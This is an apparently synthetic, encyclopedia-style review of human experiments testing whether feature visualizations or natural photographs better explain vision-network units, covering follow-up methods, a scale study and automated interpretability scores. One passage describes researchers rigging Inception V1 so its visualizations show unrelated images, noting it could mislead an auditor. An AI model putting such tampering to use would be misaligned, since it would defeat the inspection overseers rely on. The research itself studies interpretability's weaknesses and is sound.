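# How Roland Zimmermann's human studies of interpretability methods were received

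## The claim about feature visualization and the first test of it, 2017 to 2021

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that recognize images. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the picture strongly activates one chosen part of the network. A researcher then tries to work out from the picture what that part detects. Between 2020 and 2024, Roland Zimmermann, Judy Borowski, Wieland Brendel and colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, tested whether such pictures help people predict how parts of a network respond to photographs. The synthetic pictures helped, but ordinary photographs that activate the same part helped at least as much. People also found larger and newer networks no easier to understand than older ones. Defenders of the technique responded to these findings, writers on AI safety discussed them, and other researchers questioned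 the experiments or tried to replace the participants with a computed score.

### How the pictures come about

The networks in the early experiments are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer applies many small filters at every position of the image. The responses of one filter across all positions form a channel. Averaging them gives a single number for the whole image, so a researcher can treat the channel as one detector, or unit, and the number as its activation. If h(i, j; x) is the filter's response at position (i, j) to an image x, and there are N positions, the activation is

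a(x) = (1/N) Σ h(i, j; x), summed over all positions.

The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations, meaning those the unit responds to most strongly. These photographs are the unit's natural exemplars.

Feature visualization builds a new image instead. The Tübingen group tested the version of the method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. It relies on the fact that one can calculate, for every pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower a(x). Collecting these values gives the gradient, ∇a(x), and the computer moves the image a little way along it, again and again:

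x(next) = x + η ∇a(x), where η sets the size of the step.

This is gradient ascent, and Olah and his co-authors ran it for 2,560 steps per image, using a refined rule for the step size.

Without constraints, the optimization produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that strongly excites the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph. The remedy is regularization, which means any constraint that steers the process towards images with more natural structure. Olah and colleagues shifted, rescaled and rotated the image by small random amounts at every step, so that only patterns robust to such changes could build up. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies rather than its raw pixels, which reduced the fine noise. To get a varied set of pictures for one unit, they added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them.

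The article's main argument for using optimization rather than photographs was that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. The announcement that accompanied the article, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), said the team could visualize what every neuron of GoogLeNet, a strong vision network of the time, detects. The article itself was more guarded. It said that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". It granted that photographs offer more variety, since they can be chosen from the whole range of activations, while optimization generally yields only an extreme. It also showed a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that single units may not be the right pieces to study.

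The article did not measure how much people learn from looking at the pictures. Such a measurement would have been useful because the choice of regularization is partly a matter of taste and the published examples were often hand-picked.

### The forced-choice task

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than Feature Visualizations*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first such measurement for units inside a network. Brendel had the idea of studying whether humans can predict a CNN's activations. Borowski and Zimmermann were joint first authors. Borowski led the project and conducted the experiments, and Zimmermann ran the significance tests. Olah helped with clarifications.

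Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues presented *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in May 2021. The preprint's title had changed between the second and third versions, from "Feature Visualizations" to the narrower "State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization". A shorter workshop version, *Natural Images Are More Informative for Interpreting CNN Activations* (2020), already had "State-of-the-Art" later in its title.

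In each trial, the participant sat in a darkened room, chin on a rest, and judged two photographs, called query images, in the middle of a screen. Reference images on either side illustrated the unit's behaviour. Those on the right activated it very strongly, and those on the left pushed its activation as low as possible, well below zero. There were up to nine references on each side. Depending on the condition, they were feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. A control condition had no references.

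The queries were always photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants had to choose the one that strongly activated the unit. In this forced-choice task they could not abstain, and guessing would get half the answers right on average. Each photograph came with the numbers 1 to 3, from "not confident" to "very confident", so one click recorded both choice and confidence. There was no time limit, but the computer logged response times. After each answer, a green frame appeared around the correct photograph.

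Borowski told the lay participants that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked which of the two photographs in the middle would be another favourite, so they did not need to know what a unit was.

The team used Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet) with the same trained weights and visualization code as the 2017 work. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation. The weak query came from the bottom 20, and the strong one came from places 91 to 110 in the trials with nine references a side, which is still within the top quarter of one percent. They chose such extremes to learn how well people could do under the best conditions.

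The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs, and covered 45 units. The team drew 36 of the units at random from across the network's layers and chose the other nine because they looked especially interpretable. Most of those nine came from the gallery that Olah and his co-authors had published. Each participant completed 45 main trials with synthetic references, 45 with natural ones and 45 with none. The second experiment covered 80 units and had 23 participants, ten of them experts and 13 lay people. The team varied whether participants saw one reference or nine, and whether they also saw low-activation references.

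### What the participants could predict

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with feature visualizations and 92 ± 2% with natural references (margins are two standard errors). Without references they stayed close to chance, so the queries alone did not reveal the answer. When they chose correctly, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and far more often very confident.

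The authors had included the photographs as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat, and wrote that the outcome surprised them. The result held across most layers of the network and recurred in the second experiment. It also held outside the laboratory, when Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a subset of the original units with 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They ran this replication as a check before a follow-up study and reported it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

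| Experiment | Participants | Correct with synthetic references | Correct with natural references |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment, nine high and nine low references | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second laboratory experiment, nine high and nine low references | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second laboratory experiment, one high reference | 23 | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat by Zimmermann and colleagues | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

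Natural images scored higher than synthetic ones in every row, by eight to 19 points. Between the two laboratory experiments, the score for the full set of synthetic references fell by ten points, while the score for natural ones barely changed. The second experiment used a different sample of units and included lay people, and either difference might have contributed to the drop. So the ranking, which is what most later discussion quotes, is solid, but 82% is a poor guide to how much the average viewer learns from a feature visualization.

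Lay participants do not appear to have caused the drop. Experts and lay participants performed about equally well in the second experiment (p = 0.44), which Borowski and colleagues had not expected. With 23 people, the test could have missed a modest difference. The "experts" also only had to know CNNs, and not all of them had worked with feature visualizations. Borowski and colleagues found no clear trend when they split the experts by how well they knew the technique, though some of those groups contained a single person. They concluded that future studies could draw on larger pools of lay participants, and the online repeat was an early study to do so.

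Choosing units by hand made less difference than sceptics of the published galleries had feared. Participants did slightly better on the nine units chosen for interpretability than on the random ones, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59). It was significant when the two kinds of reference were pooled (p = 0.035), though the researchers judged the effect to be small. Even on the hand-picked units, participants did better with natural images than with synthetic ones.

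Results varied a good deal between units. For one unit, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with natural references (photographs) but only four with synthetic ones (feature visualizations), and for another unit these numbers were reversed. The units that people found easy tended to have references with clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs versus humans. The hard ones had references with little in common, or with a common element that matched no familiar concept. Some participants worked by elimination, identifying the photograph that activated the unit weakly and choosing the other. The researchers wrote that they were often surprised that participants found the right answer at all, and did not know how participants had done it.

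Participants also rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations of the natural ones, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral, even though the three units used came from the 2017 gallery of interpretable examples. A few participants said the visualizations were exhausting to understand. Borowski summarized this study and the follow-up more mildly in the dissertation *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022): people can learn something about a network from feature visualizations, and natural images are also useful, "sometimes even *more* useful".

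### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

An obvious objection to the comparison is that the queries are photographs. A participant with photographs as references can compare them directly with the queries, while a participant with synthetic references first has to work out what a strange, dreamlike picture would look like as a real scene. On this view, the ten-point gap measures how much that extra step hinders participants, and is little evidence of which images hold more information about the unit.

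Borowski and colleagues raised the point themselves and conceded that it might be true. They answered that feature visualizations are supposed to explain how a network responds to natural images, because those are the images that matter in real applications. If the visualizations are hard to relate to photographs, they argued, that is a shortcoming of the method. Some researchers see an advantage in synthetic images because they are not limited to what a photograph collection contains and can show whatever a unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues accepted that this could be an advantage, but thought that ever larger datasets might soon reveal as much.

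This works as a defence of the practical conclusion. Someone who wants to guess how a unit will respond to a new, clear-cut photograph should look at other photographs first. The defence does less to show that the participants with natural references *understood* the unit better, because matching colours or textures could be enough. The team's web page for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (2020) reduces the task to choosing which of the two central images is more similar to those on the right, which a person can do without any idea of what the unit detects.

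The synthetic reference images also activated the units roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried to correct for this by stopping the optimization when the synthetic images reached the photographs' activation level, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. This method therefore couldn't provide a fair comparison at equal activation.

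The paper also describes the limits of its result. Because the queries came from the far ends of each unit's range, the scores are closer to an upper limit than to how well people would do on everyday images. The researchers planned to try queries with more similar activations next. They had tested one visualization method, with settings they did not tune to individual layers, and left open whether others would do better. All the units came from a single network, which had a reputation for being easy to interpret. Predicting which image excites a unit is also only one use for an explanation. Feature visualizations might still help someone compare two networks, for example, but neither experiment tested that.

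## The reply that visualizations show causes, and later defences of the method

The main defence of feature visualization is that it shows what causes a unit to activate. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Almost every photograph that shows a dog's eye also shows its face, so someone looking at the unit's natural exemplars can't easily tell which of the two activates it. If the face contributes nothing to the activation, a synthetic image should show eyes without faces. Participants in the first study had little need to make this distinction, because they would choose the photograph with the dog whether they guessed "dog face" or "dog eye".

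Olah and his co-authors had made a similar argument in 2017, and comments on the first study prompted the Tübingen group to test the idea. On the second study's project page, Zimmermann and colleagues thank "reviewers and commenters (e.g. Chris Olah)" for stimulating the work, but do not say what Olah's comment was.

They had reasons to doubt the causal claim. Regularization makes a synthetic image legible, but it also shapes what the image shows, so part of the image may come from the method rather than the unit. The image also shows only an input that maximizes the unit's activation, not how the unit responds to other inputs. Nobody had measured whether people can use these images to identify what causes a unit to activate.

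### Covering up part of a photograph

Someone who knows what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how its response changes when part of the image is covered. Zimmermann and colleagues based their occlusion task on this idea. They used Inception V1 again, with 18 units from the first laboratory experiment, two from each of nine layers. For each unit, they searched about 600,000 ImageNet photographs for those that activated it most.

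They then took one of these photographs and placed a square patch on it, 90 pixels wide, in the average colour of whatever it covered. The patch could go anywhere, and its position changed the unit's activation. If x(p) is the photograph with the patch at position p, the two query images were

- the copy with the highest activation, where p maximizes a(x(p)), and
- the copy with the lowest activation, where p minimizes a(x(p)).

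In the first copy, the patch covered a part of the photograph that had little effect on the unit's activation, and in the second it covered the part that had the most. Participants saw the uncovered photograph above the two copies and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. As before, the instructions avoided technical terms. Participants with reference images had to work out what those images had in common and then find the copy in which that feature was easier to see.

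There were five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations.
- **Natural:** nine photographs that strongly activate the unit.
- **Mixed:** five photographs and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** the nine photographs, blurred except for one square containing the part most important to the unit.
- **None:** no reference images.

In the experiment, 323 crowdworkers and the two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, completed more than 12,000 trials. Each crowdworker saw only one condition and completed 18 main trials, mixed with three easy ones as attention checks. The main analysis used 50 crowdworkers per condition.

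### No special advantage for synthetic images

With synthetic references, participants chose correctly in 68 ± 4% of trials according to the paper's abstract, and 67 ± 4% according to its main text. They scored 66 to 67% with the three other kinds of reference, and still scored 60 ± 3% without any. The only significant differences were between the group without references and the others.

The references helped only a little, and it made little difference which kind people saw. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well someone could score by following a simple rule without references. One rule was to choose the copy in which the patch hid less of the main object. Another was to choose the copy in which it hid the less varied region, such as plain sky. Both scored 63%, but the object rule's score depends on how individual judgements are combined. Three of the authors labelled the main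 objects by hand, and in 58 of 180 trials they found no clear answer, so a coin flip was used instead. The 63% is the average of their individual scores. A majority vote among them would have scored 70 ± 2%, which is higher than the crowdworkers' average in any condition.

If synthetic images isolated causes in a way that people could use, the group shown them should have done better than the group shown photographs. The two groups were level in the second study, whereas photographs had led by ten points in the first laboratory experiment. The second study therefore counts against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing causes, but it is poor support for the view that photographs are always the better explanation.

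Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. Participants did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but worse than chance on another. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies. In some trials that difference was small even between the best and worst patch positions available, so no reference image could have made the right answer obvious.

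### Did the crowdworkers try?

Four groups scored almost the same, and none scored far above the group without references. The paid participants could simply have been clicking through the task without much effort. Zimmermann and colleagues offered several replies to this concern.

They had set exclusion rules before collecting the data. A participant had to get a full block of practice trials right within five attempts, answer two of the three check trials correctly, and not always click on the same side. They also limited how quickly someone could read the instructions and finish the experiment. Those who passed took about four to nine seconds per trial, and longer when there were references. Their choices agreed with one another more often than expected by chance, although the agreement was fairly low. Some left comments such as "I did my best", which is weaker evidence.

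The online repeat of the first experiment is a better reply. The researchers recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory, and the gap they found was larger than in the laboratory. Crowdworkers on the same platform could evidently use reference images when the images contained useful information. This shows that such participants can be attentive, but the repeat involved different people and an easier question, so it doesn't show that participants in the occlusion task were attentive.

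Zimmermann and Borowski also did the occlusion task themselves, with every image set in every condition, and scored only 1 to 6% better than the crowdworkers. They treated their own results as an upper bound for human performance.

The two had designed the task and picked the practice trials. They had also labelled the query images for the object rule before they started, and then saw the same images again in one condition after another. All of this should have raised their scores, but they still gained very little, which is good evidence that lack of effort was not holding the crowdworkers back. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because two people are a small sample and knowing a task well is different from having spent years reading feature visualizations. The study did not include an outside specialist in the technique, who might have seen more in the pictures.

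Even the authors, who built the task, scored close to the crowdworkers' 67%, so many trials may have been nearly unsolvable with any references. That could also explain the tie between conditions, because it would leave little room above the 60% baseline for one kind of image to beat another.

### What a square patch can test

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that a patch of fixed size and shape limits how precisely one can cover the part of an image that drives a unit. Their square patch was 40% as wide as the image, so in many photographs of dogs it would cover both the eyes and most of the face. The causal argument depends on cases where a person has to tell the eye from the face, and a patch this large is poorly suited to testing that. A defender of feature visualization can reasonably reply that the experiment tested a coarse version of the claim.

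The patches left the photographs recognizable to the network. For 97.8% of the images, its top five predictions before and after covering overlapped. The researchers called their task the first quantitative test of causal understanding for single units. They acknowledged that other tests were possible and suggested that others try more complex interventions.

### Better pictures: MACO and VITAL

Developers of new visualization methods took up the human tests, mostly to show that their own images were easier to understand than the older ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, started from a technical problem. The 2017 method works poorly on newer and deeper networks, where the images fill up with fine, high-frequency patterns. Their remedy, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of wave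 patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, meaning its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognize objects mainly from the phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a large set of photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image.

The image can no longer contain more fine detail than an average photograph, so one common source of noise is gone.

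Fel and colleagues reused the occlusion task to test MACO on people. They recruited 191 participants on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed 174 after excluding those who scored significantly below chance. One group saw images made with the 2017 method. Two groups saw MACO images, one with a mask that fades out unimportant regions and one without. A control group saw no reference images. Everyone judged units from VGG16 and ResNet50, which are convolutional networks, and from a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares.

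With MACO, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high as with the 2017 method when the mask was on, and 1.9 times as high without it. Compared with showing no references, the odds were about 2.0 times as high with the mask and 2.5 times as high without it. These figures are converted from the study's regression results. Images from the 2017 method gave no significant advantage over no references. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

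There are two reasons not to read this as an answer to the Tübingen findings. First, no group saw photographs, so the experiment could not show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do. Second, all the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile", so a participant who recognizes a crocodile in the synthetic image has nearly solved the trial. Researchers most need help understanding units inside the network, which often respond to things that have no name.

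Fel and colleagues also found that participants could solve the task without references, because the patch that preserved the activation often landed on the background. In a pilot study with 42 people, they placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, and even the control group, which saw no references, averaged 83% correct. For the main experiment, they moved that patch onto another object in the photograph or another part of the same object. Participants without references had scored 60% in the 2021 study, probably because the hidden units there were less closely tied to a photograph's main object.

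Fel and colleagues accepted that research had found dataset examples more useful than synthetic images, which was the central criticism. They attributed this to the synthetic images looking unrealistic and to people using them in isolation. They recommended showing them with other explanations, including crops from real photographs. They also warned that a realistic image need not be a good explanation, since an image may have to look unnatural to reveal odd behaviour in the network.

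Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further and matched a synthetic image's activations to those of real images, instead of searching for the image with the highest activation. They collected 50 real images, or crops of images, that showed the class or strongly activated the unit, and recorded the activations these produced in several earlier layers. Then they adjusted the synthetic image until its activations had a similar distribution. A picture that repeats the same eye 30 times would not match this distribution, because it would produce far more high activations than a photograph does.

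This trade is awkward for the causal argument, because distributions taken from photographs bring back the problem of the dog's face. If a unit detects animal heads and the animals usually stand on grass, the method will tend to add grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit, which should remove most of the background. How well the pictures isolate causes then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

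In the first of their two tests with people, 58 participants rated images and described some of them in their own words. VITAL did better than the older methods throughout, and the descriptions of its images came much closer to the correct class. But the design of one part of the comparison favoured VITAL, because participants rated how well each image matched crops that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL builds its images to resemble such crops as the network represents them.

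The second test followed the occlusion protocol, with 42 people and units from ResNet50. For nine units inside the network, participants were correct in 95% of trials with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 approach. The ranking is encouraging for VITAL, but Görgün and colleagues did not report a group shown photographs or one shown no references. The MACO pilot had shown that people can score high without help, so one cannot tell without a baseline how much any of the images helped.

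### The reliability of the pictures themselves

A synthetic image could be clear and still misrepresent the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of failure without human participants. Brendel was again one of the senior authors.

Geirhos and colleagues first manipulated a network deliberately so that its feature visualizations were misleading. They added a few units to Inception V1, including a small classifier that distinguished photographs from the images generated during optimization. The modified unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed the picture of a different unit or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this technique to mislead an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues thought that this would rarely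 be plausible and meant the demonstration mainly as a proof of concept.

They then tested Inception V1 without tampering with it. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a class's synthetic image were about as far from those for the class's photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

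This finding bears on the causal argument. An image produced by gradient ascent does cause a unit to respond very strongly. But if it activates the unit through a different path through the network than photographs do, it may show a cause that plays little part in the unit's response to photographs.

The last part of the paper is mathematical and concerns what one can learn from extremes alone. Suppose a person knows the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, f(max) and f(min), and wants to predict its response to a new image x. One safe guess is the midpoint, which can never be off by more than half the range:

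|f(x) − (f(max) + f(min))/2| ≤ (f(max) − f(min))/2.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that f is a neural network. For any such function, there is another that has the same extremes but behaves very differently between them.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst case. Real units may be easier to predict, and participants in the group's experiments predicted them correctly more often than chance. The same reasoning applies to photographs chosen for their extreme activations, so it gives no reason to prefer them to visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualizations to explore a network, always alongside other evidence, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They thanked Olah, among others, for discussions and feedback.

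The paper by Geirhos and colleagues had been in circulation since 2023. In September of that year, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), two researchers at Leap Laboratories, disputed the charge that the images cause unnatural activity inside the network. *Prototype Generation* presented a stricter form of feature visualization. They compared the internal activations of their images with those of natural images and reported that their method produced "natural activation paths". If so, the mismatch comes from particular methods, not from feature visualization in general. Geirhos and colleagues had allowed for this possibility and offered their comparison as a test for new methods. Natural activation paths do not get around the theorem, though, because Prototype Generation still looks for an image that maximizes an activation.

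A later human test of the method was more practical. For a contest described in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), 100 people looked at images from several methods and tried to identify a trigger planted in a network, choosing from eight options. The right answer was known in advance, and a person who found it had learned something an auditor could use. According to the account of Tagade and Rumbelow's entry, when a network has learned many other features for the same class, finding the trigger reliably would probably take larger batches of images and careful tuning, which could make the method hard to use at scale.

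## The nine-model study, its use in AI safety debate, and scoring without humans

Inception V1 was already an old network when the first two studies appeared. By then, researchers had built vision models with many times more parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and trained some of them on hundreds of millions of pictures. There were two reasons to hope that people would find the units in these newer models easier to understand.

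One reason to expect models trained on larger datasets to be easier to interpret was that they make decisions more like people do. If they do so because they rely on the same features as people, a viewer should recognize those features more easily.

The other reason comes from superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several shared units. This works as long as each feature is rarely active, because features that share units then seldom interfere with each other. But it makes single units hard to interpret, because a shared unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, like the unit for cats, foxes and cars in the 2017 article. A larger network has more units, so it could give more of its features a unit of their own.

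### Nine networks and one score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this hope in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They chose nine networks that differed in four ways.

| What differs | Networks compared |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Design | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201; ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B |
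| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each in a version trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs and a "Clip" version trained on 400 million pictures |
| Resistance to tampering | ResNet-50 and a version trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image |

Zimmermann and his colleagues drew 84 units at random from each of the nine networks and used the forced-choice task from the first laboratory experiment, with nine high-activation and nine low-activation reference images. Thirty people judged each unit, and the share of correct answers was the unit's interpretability score.

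More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The researchers discarded about 43%, though nearly a fifth of those failed only because the worker had taken part before. The 2021 study had prompted concerns about crowdworkers, and this time the researchers admitted only people with at least 2,000 approved tasks.

With natural exemplars, the networks all scored around 80%. None did better than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did worse. But most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) overstates the result when it calls GoogLeNet "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference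 of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant, so the study is better at ruling out a large benefit of scale than a small one.

Contrary to expectations, units were no clearer in networks whose decisions more closely resembled people's, or in networks that classified images more accurately. With feature visualizations, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose.

Synthetic images did worse than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left out the vision transformers because they found no trustworthy way to generate synthetic images for them. The best available method produced readable pictures only by adding large amounts of noise to the image, which they regarded as little more than a random search.

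Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated that the visualization method, tuned for years on GoogLeNet, might fit the other networks poorly. For every unit, they therefore ran the optimization until it stopped making progress, then searched for the strongest setting of the variety term at which the pictures still activated the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This removes the most obvious bias, though it does not guarantee that people will find the pictures legible. The network trained to resist tampering gave noticeably more helpful visualizations than the ordinary ResNet-50, as earlier work had predicted, but photographs were still far more helpful.

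### When the queries are less extreme

The queries behind the 80% score came from the two ends of each unit's range, which made the task easier. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried less extreme queries for ResNet-50 and its Clip version, keeping the references the same. The strong query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version of the task, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weak query was moved up from the bottom in the same way.

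Accuracy with natural references dropped sharply at the first increase in difficulty and kept falling. With synthetic references, it was already close to chance in the medium version, and the researchers did not test them in harder versions. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do, but in a training set of over a million images, more than 10,000 activate it more strongly still, and the references come from the very top of those. Participants evidently could not apply what they learned from the references to photographs that far below the top.

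Some units kept most of their score on the harder versions while others lost nearly all of it, and the easy score was a poor predictor of how much a unit would lose. This makes it harder to use the easy task to pick out well-understood units.

The harder versions would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another a little lower down, because the references would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak, with no second one at the top end, which they took as a sign that both sets of images reflect the same kind of behaviour. This evidence is limited because the check covered only 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder test. A polysemantic unit could also produce a single peak if its responses to cars and to cats overlapped enough.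 For such a unit, low accuracy would still show how little the top photographs reveal, but it would not mean that participants had misread them.

The researchers acknowledged a related assumption in their method, that each feature belongs to one unit. They argued that this can't be entirely wrong, since people do better than chance, but accepted that features could also be stored in other ways. The flat scores therefore have at least two possible explanations. Larger networks' features may be no clearer to people, or they may be clearer but spread over many units, where a test of single units would miss them.

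### The valley of confused abstractions

Some people in AI safety hope to inspect a powerful system's internals before anyone relies on it, so they care whether inspection gets harder as systems improve. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post by another writer based on long exchanges with Olah, describes a graph of how interpretability changes with model strength. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp, and interpretability rises again until models reach roughly human level. Beyond that, the concepts may still be crisp but alien to people. The early dip is called the "valley of confused abstractions", and the main example of the later rise is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older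 and weaker network.

A later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, asked whether the same holds for language models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted it, because single-layer language models had turned out easier to understand than large ones. Olah replied that people "shouldn’t take this graph too seriously". It came from a talk in about 2017, and the observations behind it were informal. He suggested several other explanations for those observations, including that the later vision models had less superposition, or that the pattern was peculiar to vision or even to the models he studied.

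Another comment on the thread linked the nine-model study as a "somewhat relevant" new paper. The commenter pasted the paper's abstract and conclusion but did not say how the study related to the conjecture.

The study does bear on the part of Olah's graph beyond GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which sits on the rising slope. The other eight networks are all larger. If the slope continued upwards, at least some of them should have scored higher, and none did. The study can't show whether there is a valley before that point, because it included nothing like AlexNet or the tiny networks that Olah mentioned. A defender of the graph could also answer that modern image classifiers have already passed the peak, or that their concepts are crisp but spread over many units. The first reply is hard to test without an agreed measure of strength, and the second is the limitation the researchers had conceded.

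### Thin uptake in AI safety writing

The studies have received little attention elsewhere in AI safety writing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a long review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other organizations. It cites the first two studies together, in half a sentence, for the claim that natural examples may serve interpretation better than synthesized ones. The claim is accurate and suitably cautious, but it concerns the choice of pictures and doesn't cover the separate finding about scale.

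In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues list serious problems with natural examples too. People read their own concepts into them, the apparent meaning can change with the dataset, and even an arbitrary combination of units can seem to have a plausible meaning. Photographs may be the better method, but that does not settle much for the reviewers, who regard both methods mainly as a source of hypotheses.

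*Observational Methods*, a section of an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, explains feature visualization at length, along with polysemantic neurons and superposition. It warns in a caption that the pictures may not show what one initially thinks. But it does not refer to the Tübingen experiments, so students would not learn from it how the technique performed in tests with people.

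The study did not prompt a real debate in AI safety. It received a comment without an argument and half a sentence in a review, and a textbook section did not mention it. A likely reason is that attention had moved to language models and to methods that look for features across many units at once. Researchers who already believed that single units were the wrong thing to study had little reason to argue over how well people understand them. The group's distance from the field is a less likely explanation, since Brendel had funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

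### The dataset and a first substitute for participants

The nine-model study had more influence through its data. Payments to participants and platform fees came to about $12,000, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They released their results as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), a dataset covering 767 units, so that others could develop a computed score that predicts the human one. The dataset records the choice, confidence rating and time taken for each response, and includes the images participants saw.

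The researchers first tested two simple predictors. A unit might be easier to understand if it responds to one small spot in an image, where people can see what activates it, or if it responds to few images. Neither property was reliably related to the human scores.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a program that examines the pictures instead of the unit. It compares each query with the nine strongly activating photographs, using an existing measure of how alike two images look to people, and chooses the query with the closest match. They checked its choices against those of IMI's participants. For the early layers of ResNet-50, the agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was weaker for later layers, so they confined most of their analysis to an early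 one.

Klindt and colleagues wanted such a measure to test the superposition hypothesis. If features are spread over several units, some combinations of units should be easier to interpret than any single unit. They grouped images by the activations they produced and treated the centre of each group as a combination of units, or a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images were to one another. The directions scored higher than single units, as expected, and recordings from the visual systems of brains gave largely the same result.

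The result is suggestive, but the scoring favored the method. Grouping images by their activations tends to put similar images together, and similar images score higher. The human data could not be used to correct for this, because participants had judged only single units. Klindt and colleagues used photographs throughout because feature visualizations had done consistently worse with people in the Tübingen experiments.

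### The Machine Interpretability Score

Klindt then started a joint project with the Tübingen group. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel kept the forced-choice task but replaced the human participant with a calculation. The calculation relies on DreamSim, a program that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements of image similarity.

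Let f(q, e) be the similarity that DreamSim assigns to a query q and a reference image e. The first step is to average it over a set E of nine references:

s(q, E) = (1/9) Σ f(q, e), summed over the images e in E.

Each query then gets a number for how much more it resembles the strongly activating references E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the query that really activates the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

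p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

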